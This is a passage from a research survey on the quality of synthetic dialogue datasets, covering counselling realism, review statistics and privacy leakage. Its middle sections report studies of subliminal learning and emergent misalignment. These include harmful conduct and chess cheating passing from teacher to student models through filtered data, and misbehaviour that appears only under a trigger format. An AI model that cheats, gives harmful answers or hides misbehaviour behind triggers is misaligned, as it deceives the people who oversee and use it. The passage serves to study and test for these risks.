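Some generators produced too many happy endings and others left the patient stuck. The Zero-shot dialogues ended well about as often as the human ones, but their counsellors spent half their turns on affirmation.

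The researchers also measured whether patients respond to what counsellors do, using conditional mutual information:

I(counsellor's turn; patient's next state | patient's current state)

This measure is zero if knowing the counsellor's strategy or emotion does not help predict whether the patient's distress will next be low, medium or high. A patient who improves on a fixed schedule could seem to respond to the counsellor, so the researchers subtracted the value they got after shuffling counsellors' turns within the same fifth of the conversation. In ESConv, the counsellor's strategy carried 0.039 bits of information about the patient's next state, and emotion carried 0.019. In a test set of 100 conversations from GPT-4o, the figures were 0.007 and 0.001.

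Better instructions fixed only part of the problem. When Gong and colleagues told GPT-4o how recovery should unfold, the share of positive endings rose from 53% to 58%, and recovery began 38% of the way through the conversation instead of 26%, compared with 56% in ESConv. Telling it to make each speaker respond to the other raised the two information measures only to 0.013 and 0.002. Three newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not close the gap either.

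ESConv is a debatable standard, because peer supporters do not behave like therapists. They talked about themselves in 11.9% of their turns, compared with 1.2% for the human counsellors in AnnoMI. AnnoMI's patients also ended positive only 27.7% of the time. A dataset of formal therapy could therefore differ from ESConv and still be realistic. The generated patients' weak response to their counsellors is more worrying, because it persisted when the prompts targeted it directly. A model trained on such dialogues might learn that distress fades after a certain number of turns, whatever the counsellor says. Gong and colleagues warn of this but did not study models trained on the dialogues.

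### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait that no reader could find in its training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on what remained. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful or deceptive conduct that the developers did not intend, also passed from teacher to student through numbers.

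Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. The teachers were copies of GPT-4.1 nano that favored one animal. They paraphrased statements about subjects such as microscopes, and a judge model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples chose their teacher's animal more often than students of a neutral teacher did, by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles. The effect was 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Paraphrases of insults to dolphins raised the preference for dolphins almost as much as neutral sentences did, by 18.1 points.

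Askin and colleagues tested something closer to a dialogue dataset. They trained a teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B, to give harmful answers, had it respond to harmless prompts on many subjects, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to remove harmful answers. On test questions, the teacher gave harmful answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Student models trained on the filtered answers gave harmful answers 57.6% of the time. The rate was 25.6% when the training data consisted of answers to mathematics problems. Some of the transfer may come from faint hints of attitude in ordinary prose that the filter missed.

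*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how a teacher model can pass a preference to a student through numbers. The researchers found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student learning to predict those numbers shifts in the same direction and acquires the preference. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it generated the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

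The explanation also accounts for the main condition, that teacher and student should share a base model, because the same direction usually means something else in a different model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found only weak transfer between different base models. The risk is therefore greatest for people who fine-tune a model from the generator's family, and they can judge it only if the dataset's documentation gives the generator's name and any fixed instructions it received. Persona prompts that change with every dialogue probably matter less, because their effects should largely cancel out.

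The training method matters too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, saw the effect with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters, but not when they updated the whole model. Feng and colleagues agree that LoRA strengthens the effect. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest LoRA setting named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when there was far more data, so "artifact" is too dismissive, especially since LoRA is widely used.

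Skills and behaviors can pass from teacher to student in this way, as well as preferences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained students only on its answers to unrelated instructions. The students' accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. In another experiment, students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each step, which a plain-text dataset does not contain.

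### Bad advice that spreads

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour caused by training on data with a narrow fault. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with data much like short dialogues. They generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and for each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o models trained on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, while models trained on the correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, among other things, when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors had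 a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, and they are also harder for dataset makers to spot.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in every OLMo, Qwen and Llama model tested, from 1 to 14 billion parameters. A model trained on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time, and training on a random 5% of the advice produced a similar rate. Removing the 20% that the guard model WildGuard scored as most harmful made no significant difference. The most influential examples also differed between models.

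Most of the datasets in these experiments were wrong throughout, so the results do not show that a few mistakes will corrupt a model. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was bad, or three-quarters of the code. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary chat and the other half was bad medical, financial or sports advice. Five of the six models showed negligible misalignment, and the sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time. A filter may also catch the problem beforehand. WildGuard told good career advice from bad almost perfectly in an equal mixture of the two.

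However, diluting bad data can hide misbehaviour without removing it. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three models on bad medical advice in which every user asked for an answer inside special tags. The models gave misaligned answers at most 1% of the time without that request and 12% to 23% of the time with it. Adding an equal proportion of good advice without tags barely changed either result. If the faulty dialogues in a dataset share a distinctive format, a model trained on them may misbehave only when a prompt uses that format.

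### Training a model before release

If some faults show only after training, a dataset maker can train a small model on the data and see what happens:

1. Choose a small model, ideally with the same base as the generator.
2. Fine-tune one copy on the dataset and another on similar data known to be sound.
3. Put the same questions to both copies and to the original model, including questions far from the dataset's subject.
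4. Investigate any misbehaviour that is clearly more common in the copy trained on the dataset.

The second copy is needed because any fine-tuning changes a model a little. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counted a fault only if its increase was statistically significant and larger than the change harmless training data caused in the same model.

Reading the data is a poor substitute for this test. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers 64 datasets with known side effects. The researchers identified a side effect in 63% of trials, against 50% for guessing, and a leading language model did so in 86%. Chen and colleagues set the harder task of predicting whether a given model would develop a given fault. Leading models did little better than chance when simply prompted.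 A system that combined a model's reading of the data with past results reached 69.7% balanced accuracy, which is high enough to help decide what to test but too low to replace testing.

Ye and colleagues also provide some support for using a small model. They found their side effects using a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and many also appeared in larger models and other model families. But they could not have found effects that appear only in large models, because they started with those visible in the small one.

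Testing a trained model adds to the work of training it. Chen and colleagues tested 16 faults with 200 multiple-choice questions each and collected 20 answers to every question, or 64,000 answers per model. Comparing three models would take 192,000 answers. Software can mark multiple-choice answers with little computation, but open-ended answers need a judge model, and repeating the training runs multiplies the work. Chen and colleagues consider testing after training slow and expensive, and they object that it creates a misaligned model before anyone catches the problem. Both objections matter less for a small model that nobody will deploy.

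A cheaper test can easily miss a harm. If a model misbehaves in one answer out of 1,000, there is a 64% chance that a test with 440 answers will include no misbehaviour. Training on a sample of a very large dataset saves money, but Feng and colleagues found that subliminal learning grows with the number of distinct examples, so the full dataset could have an effect that the sample lacks. A test that uses full fine-tuning could also miss a trait that buyers' models would pick up when trained with LoRA.

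The wording of the test matters as well. Nief and colleagues trained a model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt (a standing instruction) that introduced the trained model as ChatGPT. The trained model named wolves 97.9% of the time when tested with the same system prompt, but only 13.0% of the time without one, not far above the original 8.9%. Testers should therefore include the dataset's own prompts and formats.

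Direct questions are not enough either. When asked for a favourite animal in one word, many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen", the name of the model, yet they mentioned the teacher's animal in stories. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied preferences for 30 colours and found that students sometimes acquired a stronger preference for a similar colour than for the teacher's own. A test for only the expected colour would have understated the change.

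Testing the trained model can also reveal whether a skew in the dataset affected it. For the chest-pain dialogues, testers could describe the same symptoms twice, changing only the patient's sex, and compare how often the model recommends heart tests. If the difference is larger than in the original model, the trained model probably learned the stereotype from the dataset.

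## Human review and the estimation of remaining errors

Automatic checks leave an unknown number of bad dialogues in a dataset. To estimate that number, people have to read some of the dialogues that passed. Reviewers can also delete or repair the faults they find, but they will read only a small fraction of a dataset of a million dialogues.

### Running a review

Reviewers can easily overlook faults that their instructions do not mention. For *Dialogue is Better Than Monologue* (2025), reviewers rated how fully generated medical dialogues covered the information in a source text. In one dialogue, the doctor told the patient that the patient had died three months after a shoulder began to swell. Reviewers missed the error because the dialogue included every fact from the source.

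Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, give an unusually detailed account of a review. In their generated conversations, a language model plays a patient who may be at risk of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. Clinicians rate the replies of the AI system that the patient is talking to. The review had four stages:

1. A panel of ten people, including clinicians, researchers and former patients, wrote the criteria. They tried out each question on example conversations and kept it only if they agreed that a reader could answer it from the transcript.
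2. Six clinicians separately rated the same five training conversations, then went through their differences with the researchers.
3. At least three clinicians rated each of 151 conversations. The software rejected incomplete forms and locked each form after submission.
4. The most common answer to each question became the agreed label. Two researchers reread the transcript to settle ties and other disagreements.

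Training for reviewers can be fairly short. Reviewers of generated insurance calls had an hour of training, produced one practice dialogue under supervision and received feedback on their first three to five dialogues in *Does Collaborative Human-LM Dialogue Generation Help Information Extraction from Human Dialogues?* (Lu, Haduong and colleagues, 2023). They also corrected the text as they read, editing 58% of the turns.

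Some teams keep training their annotators during the review. For *A Benchmark for Understanding Dialogue Safety in Mental Health Support* (2023), three annotators labelled conversations in batches of 200. If their agreement on a batch was too low, they reread it and discussed their differences before continuing. Discussion makes labels more consistent, but it can spread one person's mistake to the others.

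Reviewers should not know what result to expect. Baiamonte and colleagues' annotators did not know which model had written each dialogue. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave three clinicians a mix of conversations that an automatic screen had selected or rejected, without telling them which were which.

Teams also have to decide how many people should read each dialogue. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges from simulated conversations, and 270 of the exchanges had only one reader. Using single readers allows a team to cover more material, while repeated readings show how much the result depends on the reader. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), psychologists labelled 499 generated conversations as risky, but 73 of these had been flagged by only one annotator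 each. A majority rule might have passed those 73. Flathers and colleagues released every clinician's vote, so users can apply a different rule.

### Measuring agreement

Two reviewers who each flag very few dialogues will agree on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 dialogues and each flags ten, with five flagged by both. They agree on 90 dialogues. If each flagged 10% at random, they would both flag 1% and both pass 81%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha make a similar correction for chance with larger groups of reviewers.

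Kappa can be very low when almost every dialogue is acceptable, so some researchers prefer AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. The table shows both measures for the example above and for a review in which each person flags two dialogues but never the same ones.

| Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 85 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
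| 0 | 4 | 96 | 96% | −0.02 | 0.96 |

In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores 97.05% of the time on one measure of conversation quality, yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.01.

Baiamonte and colleagues chose a statistic related to AC1 because they considered low kappa values misleading for such data. A kappa near zero does not mean the reviewers were careless. But in the second row of the table, the reviewers disagreed about every dialogue that either of them flagged, and an AC1 of 0.96 does not show this. Agreement on the bad dialogues matters most in a review meant to find them. Publishing the counts lets readers see both the high overall agreement and the disagreement about flagged dialogues.

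Agreement between reviewers also depends on how precisely they must locate a fault. The psychologists in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* had an alpha of 0.79 when judging whole conversations and 0.60 when judging single turns. In 25% of the 426 conversations that more than one psychologist considered unsafe, they disagreed by more than one turn about where the risk began.

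### Crowdworkers and experts

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared the judgments of experts, crowdworkers and language models on 200 real conversations in which one person supports another. Across 21 criteria, the median kappa between experts was 0.58. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (0.60), and crowdworkers were less reliable. Experts agreed more about visible behaviour, such as giving practical advice (0.77), than about whether a reply conveyed understanding of the other person's experience (0.29).

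Lay readers may still be good enough for comparing generators. In *NoteChat* (2023), five medical practitioners and ten people without medical training ranked generated consultations from three systems. Both groups ranked the same system first and the same one last. The practitioners also explained that patients in the dialogues recited exact doses and scan results as if they were doctors, and that some doctors began by stating a medical history they should have asked about. The lay readers only ranked the dialogues, so the study does not show whether they noticed these faults. Relying on lay readers to spot a plausible but wrong dose would be risky, and adding more of them would not help if none knew the right dose.

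Experts can also disagree sharply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI-generated replies to invented mental-health messages on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute calibration session. Intraclass correlations, which estimate how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about those on most other subjects.

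Much of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 on the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, and gave high marks only to replies that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a score that represents no expert's view.

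The clinicians in K-Bench agreed much more often, giving the same answer in 89.4% of comparisons. The two figures measure different things, but the type of question probably matters too, because K-Bench's questions are mainly about specific behaviour, with answers such as "yes", "partly" and "no". Within K-Bench, agreement fell to 65.7% when clinicians rated the severity of suicide risk.

A dataset maker could remove the psychiatrists' dispute with a rule that every assistant must identify itself as an AI. Reviewers would then agree on which dialogues break the rule, although they might still disagree about whether the rule is good. Someone has to decide whether to adopt such a rule before release, and publishing the individual ratings lets others see what that decision excluded.

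### What a clean sample proves

If a share p of the dialogues in a dataset is bad, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true share were higher than this, reviewers would find at least one bad dialogue more than 95% of the time. The table applies the rule to a release the size of SODA, which has 1,486,896 dialogues.

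| Dialogues read, none bad | Upper limit | Bad dialogues that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 44,600 |
| 300 | 1% | about 14,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,490 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 149 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But the limit is high when the sample is small. Baiamonte and colleagues had two annotators grade 50 dialogues in each language, and both gave all 50 French ones a good grade. The French part of the dataset has 12,000 dialogues, so up to 720 could still have major faults.

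A bad dialogue found in the sample still counts toward the estimated error rate after the team deletes it. With one bad dialogue among n, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 4.7 ÷ n, and with two it is about 6.3 ÷ n. A team that reads 300 dialogues and finds one bad one can claim a limit of about 1.6%, not the 1% it could claim if it had found none.

The rule also assumes that reviewers never miss a fault. Researchers can test this by planting dialogues with known faults. In *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025), medical students judged whether generated patient chats fitted a given disease. They gave the expected answer for only 74% of the 73 chats planted as wrong examples. If reviewers catch 74% of bad dialogues and find none in a sample of 300, a release of SODA's size could still contain up to about 20,000 bad dialogues, rather than 14,900.

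Reviewers catch a larger share of faults when the faults are easier to recognise. In *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), individual raters recognised about 97% of unsafe spoken dialogues made for the test. A team that plants faults to test its reviewers should therefore make them about as subtle as those it expects in its own data.

### Sampling more where the risk is higher

In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), reviewers labelled up to 40 single prompts in sessions of about half an hour. At that pace, labelling 30,000 prompts would take 750 sessions, or about 375 hours. Labelling 30,000 dialogues would take more time because each one takes longer to read.

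A team can find more faults with fewer readings by sampling heavily from dialogues that a filter scores as risky. Each reading then needs a weight to make up for the uneven selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) weights each item by 1 divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a team reads 500 high-scoring and 500 low-scoring dialogues from a dataset of one million:

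| Filter score | Dialogues | Read | Bad in sample | Estimated bad in dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Low | 990,000 | 500 | 1 | 1,980 |

The estimate is 3,980 bad dialogues, or 0.4%. Without the weights, it would be 10.1%. The estimate is very uncertain because half of it comes from a single low-scoring dialogue. Even if the reviewers had found no bad dialogues in the low-scoring group, the 3/n rule would have given an upper limit of 5,940 for that group.

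### Correcting a filter's count

A filter's own count of bad dialogues is usually wrong, because it includes false positives and leaves out false negatives. Human labels make it possible to correct the count if they show the filter's sensitivity (another name for recall) and its specificity, the share of acceptable dialogues that it passes. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the flagged dialogues come from two groups:

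flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a million dialogues, that a filter with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 2.88% of dialogues. The true rate is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 1%.

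When faults are rare, a small error in the specificity can make the corrected rate very inaccurate. If the specificity were 0.975, the true rate would be 0.43%, and if it were 0.985, the true rate would be 1.56%. At 0.97 the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible. To measure a specificity of about 0.98 to within half a percentage point, a team needs around 3,000 dialogues that people have labelled acceptable.

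Published calibration sets can be much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper make similar points. In its calibration set, a model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones. The researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates so that the margins of error reflected the small samples. Those error rates would be of no use for a filter that flagged 2.88% of dialogues, because the formula would give a negative rate.

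The formula also fails if the filter catches too little. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to only slightly more than 1. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that recognised about a fifth of the kinds of fault in conversations with transaction assistants. The judge flagged nothing in one set, and the paper points out that a zero count from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate.

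### Reading what the filter passed

Reviewers can measure a filter's precision by reading the dialogues it flagged, but to find its false negatives they must read dialogues it passed. In the example of a million dialogues, the filter passed 971,200, including 1,000 harmful ones. A random sample of 1,000 passed dialogues would contain about one harmful dialogue on average and would have a 36% chance of containing none. A team therefore needs a very large sample, or a weighted one that favours dialogues just below the filter's threshold.

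Flathers and colleagues used this kind of check to test a screen that picked out conversations about mental health from 5,000 health conversations. They gave clinicians everything the screen had selected or marked as borderline, along with 150 conversations it had left out. Most of the clinicians considered nine of the 150 (6%) relevant. This exceeded the team's limit of 5%, so they had another model search the remaining 4,209 conversations with broader criteria. It proposed 81 more, and the clinicians accepted 14 of them.

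The clinicians also read 25 new conversations from those still excluded and accepted one. This 4% rate was below the limit, so the team stopped. However, one in 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. At the original rate of 6%, the 4,209 conversations would have included about 250 relevant ones, far more than the 14 the search recovered. Flathers and colleagues acknowledge that some relevant conversations probably remain.

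The labels used to measure a filter's errors should come from the same dataset and sampling method as the count being corrected. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* points out that error rates from a convenient test set can mislead if the filter makes more mistakes on high-risk content. Human labels can also reveal errors in the check rather than in the dialogues. When people annotated 43 scenarios for *EMSDialog*, they found that the extraction tool often missed medical concepts, which made the dialogues look less complete than they were.

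### How well LLM judges agree with people

LLM judges can replace some human reading if their verdicts are close enough to people's. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched human safety judgments on 269 of 300 conversations (89.7%). That figure alone is not enough to correct the judge's count of unsafe conversations, because it does not separate unsafe conversations the judge missed from safe ones it flagged.

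LLM judges sometimes agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In K-Bench, GPT-4o matched the clinicians' agreed label on 94.2% of answers, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge was more consistent than the clinicians, but the comparison favours the judge because an agreed label is less affected by individual mistakes than one clinician's answer. If every question had two possible answers and clinicians made independent mistakes, 89.4% agreement between pairs would mean that each clinician was right 94.4% of the time, making GPT-4o about as accurate as one clinician.

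Close agreement between a judge and one person may only mean that they share the same standards. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a judge labelled 1,050 exchanges. All three agreed on 90.3%, but the judge agreed with one of the people more often than the two people agreed with each other. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten annotators checked each of a language model's labels. Individual annotators agreed with 88.1% of the labels on basic user requests but only 72.6% of those on AI responses.

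Simpler labels are easier to apply. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how AI models react when users dispute their answers. Llama 3.3 70B, acting as a judge, used four labels to classify what happened to the model's original claim. Even where two human coders agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. When the researchers reduced the choice to whether the model kept or dropped its claim, the match rate rose to 85.2%.

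*IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's judgments of 3,000 responses with those of human annotators and found a kappa of 0.64, which rose to 0.67 with partial credit for near misses. The paper interprets this increase as a sign that many of the disagreements were borderline, but an increase this small is weak evidence.

Judges' numerical scores can be too generous even when their rankings are right. In *Mind Companion* (2026), a judge gave GPT-5.2's replies to therapy clients an average of 6.65 out of 7, while mental-health professionals gave them 5.30, though both ranked the systems in the same order. Judges can also give similar scores to dialogues that experts rate differently. In *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows*, experts gave real medical dialogues average scores of 9.67 to 10 on several criteria and generated ones 7.51 to 8.49. DeepSeek-v2 scored the two sets almost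 the same, at 8.78 to 9.18 and 8.40 to 9.06. A rule such as "keep everything above 8" would have very different effects depending on who did the scoring.

### Protecting reviewers

Reading abuse, threats or accounts of suicide can distress reviewers, and some efficient sampling methods expose them to more of it. The weighted sample above includes 101 bad dialogues out of 1,000, while a simple random sample of the same size would include about four.

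*How I Aligned Your Model* kept sessions short to limit participants' exposure to harmful content. Participants first read a warning that listed the kinds of harm, and they could take breaks, skip items or stop at any time. Only people with professional experience in areas such as content moderation could take part, which excluded crowdworkers. Yu and colleagues told their annotators what to expect from the conversations between young people and AI systems, let them pause or withdraw without penalty, and gave them contact details for counselling services.

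Letting reviewers skip dialogues can distort the error estimate if they skip the most disturbing ones and the team leaves those out of the count. The team could pass skipped dialogues to another reviewer who is willing to read them, or count any that remain unread as bad when calculating the upper limit on the error rate. Neither option requires anyone to finish reading something they find distressing.

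## How personal information enters synthetic dialogues

Makers of synthetic dialogues often say that their data raises no privacy concerns. The strongest version of this argument is that if nobody used a real conversation and all the speakers are invented, there is no participant to expose. For example, an invented patient who tells an invented doctor about a drinking problem can't lose a job or a marriage because of it.

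Some recent papers claim without qualification that synthetic data protects real people's privacy. Burdisso and colleagues write that "no real user data or personal information is involved" in their DialFork dataset. *Privasis* (Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) presents 1.4 million synthetic records full of private details and describes its method as "eliminating privacy risks from actual individuals". Others add a caveat. *LLMberjack* also used fully synthetic speaker profiles, but its ethics statement adds, "we are aware of the potential data leakage from LLM training data." Lu and colleagues, who generated insurance calls, warn that a model given a random name may supply real details about someone with that name.

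The argument is right about participants. But a dialogue can also expose people who never took part in it, and their information can get in by four routes:

| Route | Example | Still open if the prompt contains no personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised training text | An invented plumber gives out a real plumber's telephone number, which the generator saw on a website | Yes |
| Real seed data | The generator repeats part of a patient's history from the notes in its prompt | No |
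| Human editors | An editor who handles insurance claims adds a detail from a real one | Yes |
| Chance | An invented speaker's name, age and town fit a real resident | Yes |

Keeping personal data out of the prompt therefore closes only one of the four routes. Training text also includes any private conversations the makers used to fine-tune the generator.

Personal information can enter synthetic dialogues through seed data, which is easy to overlook when the whole dataset is called synthetic. The medical-history dialogues in *DialogPII*, for example, took their storylines from GraSCCo, a German corpus of hospital discharge summaries. Any personal detail that remained in the corpus could have carried over into the dialogues.

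Lu and colleagues point out that the domain experts who edit generated dialogues to keep them realistic may also have access to real, private data and leak it by accident. Comparing the dialogue with the prompt would not reveal where a leaked detail came from, because the editor supplied it from memory. A team could hire editors who have never seen the private data, as long as they know enough about the subject to correct the generator's mistakes.

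### What language models remember

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text, and it can memorise some passages well enough to reproduce them. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested this with 483 email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) from the training text of Pythia, a family of research models. They gave each model the words that came before each detail in the original document. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. Models also memorised more when they were trained for longer.

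A dialogue generator would rarely receive the exact words that preceded a real telephone number, so these rates probably overstate the risk. But a model can reveal personal details without such a cue. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes prompting GPT-J, an early open model, 5,000 times with a blank email header. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails, a public archive of a bankrupt company's correspondence included in GPT-J's training text. The prompt contained no personal data, only a format associated with real emails. A prompt for a dialogue in which a clerk reads out an email could have a similar effect, though the experiment did not test this.

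Names can prompt a model to produce personal information more directly. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.2, a small model from 2024, about 28 public figures, including chief executives, athletes and federal judges, and told it not to search the internet. It returned a precise birthday every time, a consistent email address 58% of the time and a consistent home address 54% of the time.

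A model can give the same wrong address every time, so consistent answers are not necessarily correct. The evidence for birthdays is stronger because Ha and colleagues checked the birthdays in their later tests against Wikipedia. When a model gave email or home addresses that varied or made no sense, they trained it on invented ones so they could still test their method of suppressing such details.

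For their main experiments, the researchers also looked for real details that six open models all gave reliably. One of these models, GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gave the memorised details in about 96% of its answers. That rate is high partly because the researchers had selected details that every model leaked, but it shows that models newer than GPT-J have the problem too. Training a model to refuse direct questions does not solve it, because the association between person and detail remains in the model.

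None of these experiments measured how often a generator gives a real person's details to an invented speaker. The rate is probably far lower than for direct questions about celebrities, since most invented names don't identify a real person. But even a very low rate matters in a large dataset. If one dialogue in 100,000 contained a memorised home address, a dataset the size of SODA would contain about 15.

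### How the makers of Privasis looked for real people

Privasis, a dataset for research on protecting private information, appeared in February 2026. Its records include medical histories, legal documents, bank records and text messages, with an average of 39 labelled details each. The software starts with a first name from US Social Security records and randomly chosen attributes, such as age. A language model then adds a surname, passport number, telephone number, email address and other details, and writes a document about the person.

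The instructions encourage the model to use real-world details. They tell it to name the exact organisation that holds the record (the examples include the Mayo Clinic and Google) and to give precise locations with addresses or landmarks. A second step rewrites each draft up to three times and favours versions that an LLM judge finds more specific and realistic, but such details are also the most likely to belong to a real person.

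Kim and colleagues then checked whether the invented people existed. They gave 100 complete profiles to Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, an AI agent that searches the web, and asked whether each one matched a real person:

- For 77 profiles, the agent reported that the person was fabricated.
- For 15, it found several possible matches. People reviewed these and found eight with exactly the same name and seven with a similar one, but other details differed and no email address matched.
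- For three, it reported an exact match of name, sex and nationality. People rejected all three because the age and contact details were very different.
- For five, it went off topic and gave no complete answer.

In a second check, GPT-5 searched the web for 1,000 profiles and judged none of them to be real.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the profiles "do not represent real individuals". That is reasonable for the 1,000 profiles they checked, which produced no matches, but too strong for the whole dataset. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the match rate. If each of the 1,414,871 records has its own profile, up to about 4,200 could still match a real person. The true number may well be zero, but the sample is too small to show it.

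This limit also assumes that the search would have found every match. Testing the search on profiles of real people, ideally volunteers who are not famous, would show how many it misses. If it found only half of them, the limit would double to about 8,500 records. Web searches are especially likely to miss private individuals, whose passport numbers and home telephone numbers are not usually online. They also have the most to lose if such details are published.

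The check looked only for a real person who fitted the whole profile, so it would pass an invented woman with a real stranger's telephone number. It also covered only the profiles and not the finished records, to which the model had added street addresses, doctors and employers. An age mismatch is weak evidence that the model did not recall a real person, because the software chose the age at random before the model filled in the rest. The differences in contact details are stronger evidence.

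### Matches by chance

A generator can describe a real person without having memorised anything. Suppose that one person in 50,000 has a certain full name, one in 80 is a certain age, and a speaker with that name and age lives in a town of 100,000 people. The expected number of residents who fit is

100,000 × (1 ÷ 50,000) × (1 ÷ 80) = 0.025

In a million dialogues with speakers like this, about 25,000 speakers would share a name, age and town with a real resident. Invented telephone numbers match real ones even more often. If half the numbers that fit a country's format are in use, half of randomly invented numbers will belong to someone.

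These matches, which privacy researchers call phantom disclosures, reveal nothing that the dataset's makers knew about the person. If an invented speaker has HIV, a real person with the same name and age is no more likely to have it than anyone similar. The match can still do harm, because a reader who recognises the name may believe the story, and the owner of a telephone number may get unwanted calls. A disclaimer that any resemblance is coincidental may help with the false belief, but it won't prevent the calls.

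Searching for the owner of every name and number in a million dialogues is impractical. Finding and replacing the details that could belong to a real person is often easier.

### Finding personal details

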